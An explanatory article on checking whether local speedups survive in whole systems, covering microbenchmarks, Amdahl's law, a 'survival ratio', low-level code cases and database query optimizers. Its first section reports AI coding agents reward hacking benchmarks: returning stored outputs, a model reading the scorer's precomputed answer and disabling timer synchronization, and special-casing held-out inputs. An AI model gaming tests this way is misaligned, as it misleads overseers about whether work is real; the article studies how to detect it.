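# Checking whether local optimization gains survive in the full system

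## What does it mean for a gain to survive in the full system?

Programmers usually speed up software one part at a time. They rewrite a function, a database component or a numerical routine, and time the new version against the old. This kind of change is a local optimization, and the time it saves inside the part is a local gain. People who pay for the computers or wait for the answers care instead about how long the whole program takes, what it costs to run and how good its output is. A part may run twice as fast while the whole program speeds up by 2%, runs at the same speed, or slows down.

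A code change optimized against a test can improve the test result without improving the program. This is an old problem in software engineering, and AI has added to it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI coding agents produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves automated tests as the main form of oversight. One way to look for the problem is a downstream-survival check, which means installing the change in the full system and measuring whether the local gain still appears there.

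In an invented example, a company's website runs a program that prepares uploaded photographs. A batch of 10,000 photographs takes 100 seconds: 40 for decoding, 5 for resizing, 3 for correcting colours, and 52 for compressing the results and writing them to disk. The company wants to make the resizing faster.

### Scores, agents and reward hacking

The obvious way to time the resizing function is to call it many times by itself and average the results. This is a microbenchmark, a test of one small piece of code in isolation. *The Early Microbenchmark Catches the Bug* (Japke, Witzko and colleagues, 2023) compares microbenchmarks with an application benchmark, which starts the entire system and sends it realistic requests from outside. The researchers planted three slowdowns of adjustable severity in a flight-booking service, and the microbenchmarks detected each one at a lower severity than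 the application benchmark did. The application benchmark sometimes reported a speedup when the researchers had only added slowdowns. But a microbenchmark leaves out how the parts of a system affect each other, and programmers typically replace outside services with stand-ins while it runs.

Suppose now that the company gives the job to an AI agent, here a language model that writes code, sees how the code scored and tries again. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a well-known system of this type, language models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and the scores help determine which programs go into the next prompt. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) uses a simpler search loop that keeps one current best program. In each round the model proposes one revision, the test equipment compiles it, checks its output and times it, and the revision replaces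 the current best only if its score is higher.

The proxy metric is the measurement that such an agent can see and is rewarded for improving. In the example, it is the microbenchmark time for resizing. The downstream metric measures the whole photo program on realistic uploads by seconds per batch, cost, and whether the pictures still look right.

An honest agent might find a resizing method that needs half the time. Another agent might notice that the microbenchmark passes in the same test photograph at every call, and write a function that resizes the picture once and returns the stored copy from then on. The output is correct and the measured time drops to almost nothing. Agents do this in practice. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports speedups above 1000× for some early versions of a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, because the code could return outputs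 stored from the first run and still pass the correctness checks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a more elaborate case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Asked for a fast kernel, OpenAI's model o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the answer the scoring system had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the synchronization that the timer depended on.

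Reward hacking means raising a proxy metric by means that defeat the metric's purpose. Published definitions differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable relative to the true reward if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require that the proxy tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour and stops tracking it once a system optimizes the proxy. *EvilGenie* (2025) defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. A faster function that fails to help the full system is not necessarily a case of reward hacking, because the speedup can be achieved without defeating the metric's purpose. Reward hacking also doesn't require bad intent. Gallego told none of the three models in his experiments to cheat, and several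 of them still produced code that was useful for little besides the benchmark.

### Five stages of testing

Between a good microbenchmark score and a better live service lie five kinds of test, each closer to real use than the one before.

The easiest check is clean re-measurement, which means running the same benchmark again in a fresh process on a quiet machine and checking the output more strictly. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, did this for kernels written by a language model. They timed each kernel over 100 trials alongside the standard versions in the same process. Three claimed speedups did not hold up, while 22 kernels passed. One kernel with a score of 283× had written only 0.3% of its output, and the benchmark accepted the rest because the correct values were so close to zero that they fell within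 its tolerance. Re-measurement can also introduce errors. An early timing loop let the GPU's clock speed drop between trials, which led them to temporarily withdraw a real result.

The next stage tests held-out configurations, which are input sizes, parameter settings or kinds of data that nobody measured while the agent was optimizing. For the photo program, these might be very large pictures or black-and-white ones. Gallego reserved one such configuration per task and scored it once, after the search had ended. This stage exposes code tuned to the benchmark's inputs, including code that detects the benchmark's settings and treats them differently from all others (fingerprinting). It is weaker evidence of survival because it still times the component alone, and a resizing function can be twice as fast at every picture size without saving the company anything.

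Composition tests run the changed part together with other changed parts. For example, the new resizing function may have to rearrange its input first because a second agent's rewritten decoder delivers pixels in a different order. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of test in a benchmark for GPU code. In independent mode, each candidate runs on top of the ordinary production versions of everything it calls. In composed mode, all of an agent's winning candidates are active at once. In sequential mode, the agent writes the larger modules afresh on top of its own finished smaller ones. The composition effect is the change in a component's correctness or speed between the first two modes, and it can be large. On its own, one block of an object-detection model ran 30.3× faster than the production version, but it ran only 7.2× faster when combined with the same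 agent's other parts.

An end-to-end test runs the complete workload. For the company, this means timing a full batch of typical uploads from start to finish and checking the pictures. Oliaro and colleagues put the new kernels into complete models and feed them real requests. They also run the unchanged model twice to measure how much its outputs differ between runs. End-to-end tests can reveal faults that no smaller test can show. For example, Oliaro and colleagues note that a kernel that is 1.5× faster on one GPU can still slow down a model that is spread over several GPUs.

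The last stage is production, where a change runs under real load from real users for weeks or months. Google DeepMind reports that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve ran in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. That figure is a full downstream measurement, which deployment alone does not provide. *KernelEvolve* (2025), on Meta's system for generating kernels, describes code in production use and reports speedups of 1.2 to 17 times over standard PyTorch versions, but these are speedups of the kernels and do not show how much faster the services became.

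Composition, end-to-end and production tests directly check whether a gain survives downstream, because each measures the change together with parts it has to work with. Tests on held-out configurations give related but weaker evidence. Clean re-measurement only establishes that there was a local gain.

### How much of a local gain should survive

Doubling the speed of one function usually makes the whole program less than twice as fast. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is a short calculation of how much speedup to expect. *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), the paper in which he made the underlying argument, discusses the limits of computers with many processors.

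Let T be the old running time of the whole workload. Component i takes up a share sᵢ of it, so it runs for sᵢT seconds. Let σᵢ be the component's speedup, its old time divided by its new time. After the change it runs for sᵢT/σᵢ seconds, and the time saved is

sᵢT − sᵢT/σᵢ = sᵢT(1 − 1/σᵢ).

Adding this up over all the changed components and dividing by T gives the saving as a fraction of the old running time:

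saving = Σ sᵢ(1 − 1/σᵢ).

The end-to-end speedup, old running time over new, is then 1/(1 − saving).

In the photo program, resizing takes 5% of the time. At σ = 2, the saving is 0.05 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.025, or 2.5%. The batch takes 97.5 seconds instead of 100, an end-to-end speedup of about 1.026×. Colour correction takes 3% of the time. If another rewrite makes it 1.235× faster, the saving is 0.03 × (1 − 1/1.235) ≈ 0.0057, or about 0.6%. Agarwal and colleagues use the same two numbers, and 1.235× was the median speedup among the 22 kernels that passed their re-test. Both rewrites together should save about 3.1%.

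The share s caps the saving, because as σ grows without limit, 1/σ goes to zero and the saving approaches s. Even a resizing function that took no time at all would save only 5 seconds in 100. A buyer therefore needs to know the share as well as the speedup in a benchmark report, and the share varies widely. Agarwal and colleagues found that the addressable fraction, the part of running time in operations that new kernels could plausibly speed up, ranged from 8.9% to 58.2% across seven AI workloads.

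A small end-to-end gain is not by itself a sign of cheating. AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, and total training time fell by 1%. Google DeepMind's announcement does not give the kernel's share of training time, but a share of about 5% would fully explain the difference between the two figures.

### The survival ratio

A gain needs an explanation when it is smaller than Amdahl's law predicts from the local speedup. The survival ratio is the measured end-to-end saving divided by the predicted saving. For the honest resizing function, the predicted saving is 2.5 seconds per batch. If the company measures a saving of 2.4 seconds, the ratio is 0.96, and the gain has survived even though the program is barely faster.

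A ratio near 0 means that the local gain vanished. The stored-copy trick has a ratio near 0 because its 1000× speedup predicts a saving of almost 5 seconds, but every photograph in a real batch is new, so the stored copy is useless and the program takes as long as before. A legitimate optimization can also have a ratio near 0. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) gives the example of a loading animation that plays while a file downloads. The animation runs exactly as long as the download does, so it looks like a promising target in an ordinary profile, but drawing it faster does not make the file arrive any sooner.

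A ratio below 0 means the change slowed the system down. Curtsinger and Berger found this surprisingly often in programs whose parts run at the same time and compete for a shared resource. Speeding up one part makes it interfere more with the part that everything else is waiting for. A ratio above 1 means the system saved more time than the calculation allows. The new function may leave more fast memory free for other code, or the estimate of the function's share of the running time may have been too low. The extra saving can also come from a fault in the new function. If a resizing function returns smaller pictures than the company ordered, compression gets faster too, and the batch might finish 10 seconds sooner, for a ratio of 4.

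The ratio is reliable only if the prediction is. The formula assumes that the components run one after another and that nothing else changes. The component's share of running time and its speedup must also come from the same setting, with the same inputs and the same old version as the baseline. Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *KernelOPT*, show how easily this last condition fails. One of their kernels was 30.75× faster in isolation, while the model containing it ran at 0.994× its former speed. They decline to compute how much of the gain was lost, even though the slowdown suggests a ratio below 0, because they had not measured the kernel's share of the model's running time and the two comparisons could have different baselines. The ratio is also unreliable when the predicted gain is very small. If the predicted saving is 0.57 seconds and batch times vary by a second either way,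 the measured ratio can fall anywhere from about −0.75 to 2.75.

### False alarms and misses

Without a prediction of the end-to-end gain, an honest local gain that fails to survive can be mistaken for a hack. An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix to *SpecBench* skipped this prediction. It took 43 kernel tasks, placed each optimized kernel in a full training run, and counted reward hacking whenever the isolated speedup was above 1.0× and the change in training speed was not, or the full run failed. This rule classified 73.8% of the optimizations as hacks. It grouped stored answers with honest kernels that crashed in a new setting and honest kernels that accounted for a tiny share of the running time. An honest change worth 0.6% will measure at or below 1.0× nearly half the time if the measurement noise is much larger than 0.6%. The 73.8% therefore measures how often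 gains failed to survive, and the rate of reward hacking among those failures could be far lower.

The gain from a change can survive or fail whether or not the change is honest, so there are four cases. Here, a gain "fails" if its survival ratio is below 1 by more than noise can explain.

| | Gain survives | Gain fails to survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest change** | Correct pass: resizing is twice as fast and each batch takes about 2.5 seconds less | False alarm: resizing is twice as fast, but it ran while the program was waiting for the disk anyway |
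| **Reward hack** | Miss: the pictures come out smaller than ordered, and the batch finishes sooner | Correct catch: the function returns a stored copy of the test photograph, which no real upload matches |

A false alarm is an honest gain that the check flags. Many false alarms are benign failures, real improvements that do not show because the system had no room to benefit from them. One of Gallego's wave-simulation kernels was 1.26× faster on the sizes the agent could measure but no faster on the held-out size, where the old and new versions both ran at 97% of what the hardware allows. A miss is a reward hack that the check passes. In three of Gallego's tasks, the written instructions happened to reveal the held-out configuration. Some of the winning kernels contained a special branch for that case and passed with large speedups. Both examples come from held-out tests, but the same logic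 applies at the later stages. The miss in the table also depends on what the company measures, because a check on running time alone would pass the undersized pictures that a check on dimensions would catch.

A full-system test can show which column a change belongs in, but someone has to read the code to decide which row. METR found that telling a clever optimization from a brittle hack often takes specialist knowledge, even on tasks with automatic scoring.

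## Why do faster pieces of low-level code often fail to speed up whole programs?

Low-level code is the software closest to the hardware. It includes the routines that copy and compare blocks of memory, the allocator that gives programs memory, and the machine instructions that a compiler generates from source code. Nearly every program depends on it, and engineers have tuned it for decades, often with microbenchmarks. Many of their gains were real but shrank or reversed in the full program, and in several cases the engineers worked out why.

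### A small share of the running time

The simplest explanation is that the program spends little time in the part that became faster, which limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). *automemcpy* (Chatelet, Kennelly and colleagues, 2021) measured the share of running time spent in memcpy, the standard routine for copying a block of memory, for 12 programs from SPEC, a widely used benchmark suite. In ten of the programs the share was 1.1% or less, so a faster memcpy could speed them up by only about 1%. In h264ref, a video encoder, the share was 24%.

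Chatelet and colleagues wrote a new memcpy for Google's data centres. In microbenchmarks on Intel's Skylake server processors, it was 1.38 times as fast as the version in glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Together with new versions of two related routines, it increased the requests per second of one of Google's main services by 0.65% ± 0.1%. They estimate a gain of 1% across all of Google's machines. They don't report what share of the service's time the three routines took, so these figures aren't enough to compute a survival ratio. If all three became 1.38 times as fast, a combined share of about 2.3% would explain the result.

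For the video encoder, Chatelet and colleagues measured both memcpy's share of run time and its local speedup inside the running program, so the predicted saving can be calculated properly. Memcpy took 24.35% of run time, and a version specialized for this encoder ran 1.80 times as fast as glibc's. The predicted saving is 0.2435 × (1 − 1/1.80), or 10.8%. The whole program ran 1.11 times as fast, a saving of 9.9%, so the survival ratio is about 0.92.

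### Unrealistic inputs

The specialized routine did well because it matched the encoder's inputs, which were copies of zero bytes, one byte or a very large number of bytes. In Google's services, 96% of memcpy calls move 128 bytes or fewer. When Chatelet and colleagues put the version tuned for those services into the encoder, memcpy ran at 0.96 times its old speed and the program at 0.99 times. On the same generation of processor, that version had scored 1.39 in microbenchmarks based on Google's copy sizes.

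Amdahl's law predicts the encoder's slowdown almost exactly from the local speed measured inside the encoder, but not from the microbenchmark's figure of 1.39. A low survival ratio may therefore mean simply that the microbenchmark used the wrong data. Larger tests can have the same fault. In the guide *Performance Tip of the Week #39*, Google engineers Kennelly and Evlogimenos (2021) warn that a load test may cover only some of the request types that live servers receive.

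### Warm caches

A processor keeps recently used data and instructions in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory. *Performance Tip of the Week #83* (Kennelly, 2024) reports that processors across Google's machines spend 40–50% of their time waiting for data. A microbenchmark usually avoids most of this waiting because its small amount of data stays in the cache from one call to the next, a state engineers call a warm cache.

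Kennelly and Evlogimenos give the example of a function that keeps the lowest few bits of a number and discards the rest. It can calculate the required bit pattern with a few instructions or look it up in a precomputed table. The table may be faster in a microbenchmark because it stays in the fastest cache. In a large program, other data may push it out between calls, and fetching it from main memory can take hundreds of processor cycles. If the lookup is 2 cycles faster than the calculation when the table is in the cache and 200 cycles slower when it is not, the table slows the program down when it is missing on more than about one call in a hundred.

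A better microbenchmark can reveal this problem. When Google's engineers developed a new type of hash table, a common structure for looking up data, they timed each operation in two tests. In the first, the data was always in the cache. In the second, they used more tables than the cache could hold and picked one at random each time. Chatelet and colleagues chose to keep all their test data in the fastest cache, which made their results easier to reproduce and compare between processors. They acknowledge that this leaves out large copies, and that their small test program puts less pressure on the instruction cache than a real application does.

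### Fast code that slows its callers

Instructions take up cache space too. The glibc version of memcmp, which compares two blocks of memory, is about 6 KB of hand-written machine code that uses separate techniques for different sizes. Kennelly and Evlogimenos report that 99% of the cycles spent in it are spread over 41 cache lines, the fixed-size blocks that make up a cache. That is about 2.6 KB, or 8% of a 32 KB instruction cache. When a program calls memcmp, these instructions can push the program's own instructions out of the cache, and the processor then has to fetch the program's instructions again after the call.

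Each of the routine's small optimizations could look worthwhile in microbenchmarks, because none had a visible downside there. Google's engineers saw the effect more directly while developing their memcpy. Some versions that were faster in microbenchmarks had more code and did worse in whole-application tests than smaller versions that had seemed slower. Kennelly and Evlogimenos do not give the size of the difference. Timing the routine inside the live program would also miss part of the slowdown, because some of the delay appears in the functions that call it.

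The version that Chatelet and colleagues tested in the service is 377 bytes, compared with 765 for the glibc version. They attribute its good performance on Google's workloads partly to its smaller size, but report no experiment that separates the effect of size from that of faster copying. They also generated 290 other versions automatically, and the best of these scored 1.53 on Skylake processors, compared with 1.38 for the hand-written one. They report no service measurement for that version, and say it is crucial to test any such candidate in production.

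### Memory layout

Changing one function can also move other code and data to different addresses. Caches and other parts of the processor use those addresses to decide where to store them and to predict what comes next, so a program can become faster or slower for reasons unrelated to the quality of the change.

Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, tested how far this could distort an ordinary measurement. They asked whether the compiler setting -O3, which applies more optimizations than -O2, makes programs faster, using 12 SPEC programs, two types of Intel processor and one simulated processor. For each program, they divided the running time under -O2 by the running time under -O3, so a result above 1 favours -O3. They then varied two details that should not matter.

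One detail was link order, the order in which a program's separately compiled files are joined. The researchers built each program with the default order, an alphabetical order and 31 random orders, and ran each build five times at each setting. For perlbench, a version of the Perl language interpreter, the result ranged from 0.92 to 1.10. On the newer Intel processor, five of the 12 programs ran faster with -O3 than with -O2 under some link orders and slower under others. The best link order for perlbench on one processor was not the best on the other.

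The other detail was the size of the Unix environment, a block of text settings that the operating system passes to every program. As the researchers lengthened a setting that no program used, the result for perlbench rose and fell between 0.91 and 1.07. For lbm, a fluid simulation, it ranged from 0.88 to 1.09. The environment sits next to the stack, where a program keeps its temporary variables, so a longer environment shifts those variables to new addresses. When the researchers fixed the stack's starting address, the effect disappeared in every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another part of its memory.

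Mytkowicz and colleagues call this measurement bias, meaning that the experimental setup favours one of the two versions being compared. Repeating the run does not remove the bias, because the layout is the same each time. The newsletter *Musings on computer systems* gives the example of a change that speeds up many related programs by 5% on average but slows one of them by 3% on every run, because unrelated data happens to land in a worse place.

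Typical gaps are smaller than the extreme cases suggest. On the newer processor, the median gap between a program's best and worst result was 2 percentage points for link order and 1 point for environment size, compared with 8 and 4 points on the older one. But even these gaps are large compared with the savings that often have to be detected when checking whether a local gain survives in the full program. An unlucky layout could completely hide the 2.5% that the faster resizing function saves in the photo program.

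Averaging over several programs did not remove the measurement bias. Mytkowicz and colleagues averaged the benefit of -O3 over all 12 programs in each of 66 setups, and this average varied by 7%. They also examined 88 conference papers with experimental sections. The median reported speedup was 10%, and none of the papers dealt adequately with measurement bias.

### Randomizing the layout

One remedy is to measure both versions in many setups and compare the averages. Mytkowicz and colleagues combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes for perlbench and ran each of the 484 setups three times. The average speedup from -O3 was a factor of 1.007 ± 0.003, or about 0.7%. A single setup could have shown a large gain or a large loss.

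Curtsinger and Berger (2013), in *STABILIZER*, automated this approach. Their tool places a program's functions, stack data and newly allocated objects at random addresses. It also moves the functions and changes the stack spacing every half second while the program runs. A long run therefore samples many layouts. If the running time with layout i is tᵢ, the total over n layouts is

T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ.

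If the layouts are independent and their times have standard deviation σ, the average time over n layouts has standard deviation σ/√n. A batch of photographs that takes 100 seconds would pass through about 200 layouts, so a layout effect of 3% would shrink to roughly 3%/√200, or 0.2%, small enough to leave a 2.5% saving visible. The total also tends towards a normal distribution, so standard statistical tests can be used. With all randomization switched on, the tool slowed programs by a median of 6.7%.

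Curtsinger and Berger used the tool to compare the optimization levels of LLVM, another widely used compiler, on 18 SPEC programs. Going from -O2 to -O3 made a statistically significant difference in nine programs, three of which became slower. When they tested for an overall effect across the suite, the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the setting had no effect, was 0.264, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. They concluded that the effect of -O3 over -O2 is indistinguishable from random noise.

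That conclusion applies to the suite as a whole, since tests on individual programs did find gains and losses. Failing to detect an overall effect in 18 programs also does not prove that there is none. The suite-wide test is demanding: between -O1 and -O2, 17 of the 18 programs changed significantly, three of them for the worse, yet the overall p-value was 0.09. Curtsinger and Berger describe -O2's impact as significant, but it is significant only at the looser 90% confidence level.

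These experiments used processors and compilers that are now old, so their exact figures may not carry over, but the problem remains. Kennelly and Evlogimenos, whose guide Google updated in 2025, warn that small shifts in where code sits in memory can change memcpy's measured speed by 20%. For several years, Google's compression library Snappy contained instructions that did nothing except keep one loop at a favourable address. Fixing the measurement is harder than it was in 2013, because Curtsinger and Berger's original tool is no longer maintained. Rosbach's *Stabilizer* offers a modified version for LLVM 12, but reports crashes when it randomizes code or stack positions.

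### Contention with other work

A microbenchmark usually runs alone on a machine, while a server in a data centre may run hundreds of services at once. These services share the connection to main memory, which can carry only a limited amount of data per second. An optimization that speeds up one program by using more of this bandwidth can slow down all the others.

One example is the hardware prefetcher, a circuit in the processor that guesses which data a program will need next and fetches it early. *Limoncello* (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that processor designers commonly tune prefetchers on benchmark suites such as SPEC. On the server processors studied in the paper, prefetching increased the memory traffic of SPEC programs by 30–40%. This extra traffic does little harm on a lightly loaded machine, but on a busy one, requests for data that programs need immediately have to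 wait behind prefetch requests, some of which are based on wrong guesses.

Jain and colleagues switched the prefetchers off on tens of thousands of Google's machines. Cache misses rose by 20%, but each request to main memory took 15% less time. Some services benefited greatly. A search application handled over 10% more queries per second, and a machine-learning model server handled over 30% more. Across all the machines, however, average performance fell by 5%. Copying, compression, hashing and data transmission became slower, while the remaining code, taken together, became faster. A microbenchmark of memcpy would have shown that prefetching speeds up copying, but not that it slows down the surrounding code.

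Their system, Limoncello, therefore switches the prefetchers off only when memory traffic stays above 80% of a machine's limit, and on again when it stays below 60%. The engineers also added prefetch instructions to the routines that had slowed down, where the next data needed can be determined exactly in the code. Applications on busy machines handled about 10% more requests after the rollout, but it took several weeks, so other changes to Google's machines in that period may have contributed. The evidence that prefetchers slow down memory access is stronger, because experiments compared machines with and without them at the same time.

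### A slower part that makes the program faster

Sometimes the best change for the whole system makes the changed part slower. *Beyond malloc efficiency to fleet efficiency* (Hunter, Kennelly and colleagues, 2021) describes Temeraire, a redesign of part of TCMalloc, the memory allocator that Google's programs use. Engineers had previously tried to reduce the time spent in the allocator. Temeraire does some extra work there to choose better places for the program's data.

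Where data sits affects how quickly the processor can find it. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor must translate into physical locations. It keeps recent translations in a small cache called the TLB, and Google's programs spent about 20% of their cycles waiting for translations missing from it. Each entry normally covers a 4 KB page of memory, but it can cover a 2 MB "hugepage", 512 times as much. Temeraire packs data tightly onto hugepages that are already in use, so that others empty completely and can be returned to the operating system intact.

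In one advertising service, ads2, the allocator's share of processor cycles rose from 2.7% to 3.5%, but the share spent looking up missing address translations for data reads fell from 27.4% to 10.3%. The service handled 3.42% more requests per second for the same processor time.

The survival ratio is meaningful only when there is a local gain, and here there was none. The service handled 3.42% more requests, so each one needed about 3.3% less processor time, but the allocator's part of that time grew by about a quarter. From that growth, Amdahl's law would predict that each request takes 0.7% longer. Dividing the measured saving of 3.3% by a predicted saving of −0.7% gives a ratio of about −5, which looks like a severe slowdown even though the service became faster. A check that required a local gain before running the full system would have rejected Temeraire for this service before its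 benefit could be measured.

The allocator's average share of cycles across all of Google's applications fell slightly, from 5.2% to 5.0%. Eight applications that regularly return unused memory to the operating system gained 7.7% in throughput on average. Tensorflow, a machine-learning program, gained 26%, and the other seven averaged about 5%. Hunter and colleagues also compared a random 1% of Google's machines running the new allocator with another random 1%. The machines with the new allocator completed 1.2% more instructions per cycle. The researchers had no measurements of application throughput from that trial, but because the machines were chosen at random, it is good evidence that the benefit extended beyond a few selected services.

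An AI agent rewarded for speeding up memory allocation might easily remove a smaller feature of the same allocator. Each time TCMalloc hands out an object, it also prefetches the next object of the same size, before the program requests it. Kennelly and Evlogimenos report that this prefetch accounts for over 70% of the cycles on the allocator's fastest path, and that removing it looks beneficial in microbenchmarks. Google keeps it because the memory for the next request is then already in the cache, and Hunter and colleagues confirmed in large-scale experiments that applications run faster with it. An agent that deleted it would make the allocator itself faster but slow down the applications that use it.

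### How far to trust a microbenchmark

Microbenchmarks are still useful for detecting speed changes in the code they cover, as Japke and colleagues found with their planted slowdowns. The examples from Google concern a different task, predicting how much faster the whole application will run.

Google's engineers test changes to search in four steps: microbenchmarks of basic operations, load tests of a single server process, load tests of many processes together, and production. Kennelly and Evlogimenos write that it is "not uncommon" for microbenchmarks and production to disagree, and less common for the two load tests to disagree. They give no rate, and their examples are cases that experienced engineers chose because they were instructive, so the examples show that local gains sometimes fail but not what fraction do.

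Speed is the main reason to keep using microbenchmarks. *Performance Tip of the Week #75* (Kennelly, 2023) illustrates the choice with two hypothetical oracles, one that is right 90% of the time and answers in ten minutes, and one that is right 99% of the time and takes a month. An engineer who gets an answer in minutes can try many more ideas and reserve the slower tests for the promising ones. If a promising change then fails in the load test, Kennelly and Evlogimenos advise finding out why and correcting the microbenchmark, which probably doesn't measure what its author intended.

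## Why do better database components often fail to make queries faster?

A query in SQL, the usual language for databases, describes the rows of data a user wants. A component called the query optimizer chooses how to find them, and a bad choice can make a query take a hundred times longer than a good one. Researchers have often judged new optimizer components by a proxy metric, how accurately they predict row counts. Large gains in that accuracy sometimes leave the downstream metric, query time, unchanged.

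### How an optimizer picks a plan

Suppose the photo company also sells prints and wants to list every order that a customer in Norway placed for a landscape photograph. The data is in three tables: orders, customers and photographs. The database must join them by matching each order with its customer and its photograph. It can join the orders with the Norwegian customers first, or with the landscape photographs first. Both ways produce the same list, but one may leave far fewer rows for the second join.

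The optimizer first estimates how many rows each partial result will contain, a number called its cardinality. Counting the rows exactly would mean running much of the query, so the optimizer relies on stored statistics. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, estimates the size of a join between tables T₁ and T₂ as

|T₁| × |T₂| / max(d₁, d₂),

where |T| is a table's number of rows and d is the number of distinct values in the column to be matched. If 100,000 orders come from 20,000 customers, 200 of them Norwegian, the estimate is 100,000 × 200 / 20,000 = 1,000 orders. The formula assumes that all customers order equally often. PostgreSQL also assumes that separate conditions are independent, so if Norwegians are unusually fond of landscapes, its estimate for the whole query will be too low.

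Next, a cost model converts the row counts into an estimated cost for each join. Finally, the optimizer searches through the possible plans, which differ in join order and join methods, and picks the one with the lowest total estimated cost. A better row count can speed up the query only if it changes which plan the optimizer picks.

### Large improvements that change nothing

The standard measure of accuracy is the Q-error, the larger of estimate/truth and truth/estimate. A perfect estimate has a Q-error of 1. If the true count is 100, estimates of 10 and 1,000 both have a Q-error of 10.

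In the print example, suppose that joining with customers first produces 1,000 rows, joining with photographs first produces 10,000, and a plan's cost is this number of rows. The table shows two improvements to the estimates.

| | Estimate, customers first | Estimate, photographs first | Plan chosen | Rows actually produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large improvement: before | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Customers first | 1,000 |
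| Large improvement: after | 1,000 | 10,000 | Customers first | 1,000 |
| Small improvement: before | 3,300 | 3,000 | Photographs first | 10,000 |
| Small improvement: after | 2,900 | 3,000 | Customers first | 1,000 |

Cutting one Q-error from 100 to 1 leaves the query plan unchanged, but cutting another from 3.3 to 2.9 changes the plan so that the first join produces a tenth as many rows.

A more accurate estimate can even lead to a worse plan. *Flow-Loss* (Negi, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two possible first joins produce 5 and 8 rows. An estimator that doubles both numbers, to 10 and 16, still ranks them correctly. Correcting only the second estimate makes the optimizer compare 10 with 8, so it wrongly picks the second join.

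### What wrong estimates cost

Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015), in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, measured how much errors in row-count estimates affect query running times. They loaded data from the Internet Movie Database into five database systems and wrote 113 queries with 3 to 16 joins, now known as the Join Order Benchmark. To isolate the effect of the estimates, they ran the queries in PostgreSQL with each system's estimates and compared the running times with those from the true row counts.

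52% of PostgreSQL's row-count estimates for the results of three joins were off by a factor of 10 or more. Yet 38% of the queries took about as long as they did when the optimizer was given the true counts, and only about 11% took more than ten times as long. A few queries ran faster with the wrong counts, because errors in the cost model led the optimizer to choose slower plans when it had the true counts.

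Most of the queries that failed to finish in a reasonable time did so because the optimizer estimated very few rows and chose a nested-loop join, which compares every row on one side with every row on the other. When Leis and colleagues disabled nested-loop joins of this kind, every query finished and none became slower. They also let PostgreSQL enlarge the hash tables for another type of join as a query ran. After both changes, fewer than 4% of the queries took more than twice as long as with the true row counts. The estimates were as bad as before, but perfect ones would have made little further difference.

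That changed when the researchers added more indexes, which let the database find matching rows without reading a whole table. Indexes generally make queries faster, but they also give the optimizer more ways to choose a slow plan. With the added indexes, 40% of the queries took at least twice as long as they did with the true row counts. How much time a better estimator saves therefore depends on the rest of the database, including its indexes.

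### The most accurate estimator was not the fastest

Since then, many researchers have trained machine-learning models to estimate row counts. Han, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Cardinality Estimation in DBMS*, put more than a dozen old and new estimators into PostgreSQL and ran 146 queries on data from a question-and-answer site about statistics. The queries took 11.34 hours with PostgreSQL's own estimates and 5.69 hours with the true row counts, so better estimates could save about half the time. On an older and simpler set of queries, better estimates could save only 14%.

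These limits cap the possible saving, as Amdahl's law does for a faster component. A survival ratio needs a predicted time saving, which a lower Q-error doesn't provide, but the time saved can be compared with the time that perfect estimates would save. FLAT, a learned estimator, achieved 96% of the possible saving, finishing in 5.92 hours. BayesCard, which had the best Q-errors, achieved 74% and took 7.16 hours. MSCN, another learned estimator, had much worse Q-errors than PostgreSQL but finished about three hours sooner.

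BayesCard's plans ran 1.35 hours slower than FLAT's, and a single query accounted for 1.31 of those hours. That query took 3.23 hours with BayesCard's estimates and 1.92 hours with FLAT's. BayesCard's estimates for it were nearly perfect except for the last join, which was seven times too low. PostgreSQL therefore chose a slow method for a step that took up 99% of the query's running time. When Han and colleagues replaced the estimate with one seven times too high, which has the same Q-error, PostgreSQL chose a method that was twice as fast. The result is good evidence against Q-error, but one query is weak evidence that FLAT is generally better.

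FLAT, however, was slow to produce estimates. On the short queries, its plans ran in 14.3 seconds in total, compared with 44.7 for PostgreSQL's, but planning took 41.5 seconds instead of 4.8, so the queries took longer overall. FLAT also did worse than BayesCard when the data changed. Han and colleagues trained both estimators on the older half of the data, then added the rest and updated them. The running time of FLAT's plans rose from 5.80 to 7.04 hours, while BayesCard's total stayed at 7.16.

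### Retesting learned optimizers

Other researchers have trained models to choose the whole plan, or to steer the existing optimizer towards a better one. In *Neo*, an early example, Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2019) reported performance similar to that of leading commercial optimizers and sometimes better. Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger (2023), in *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*, retested Neo and four later systems against PostgreSQL, counting both the time each model spent choosing a plan and the time the plan took to run.

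Lehmann and colleagues paid particular attention to how researchers divide queries between training and testing. The 113 queries of the Join Order Benchmark come from 33 templates, and queries from the same template join the same tables and differ only in their filters. If one variant is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model may reuse the join order it learned in training. They therefore used three kinds of split: one variant of each template held out, queries held out at random, and whole templates held out.

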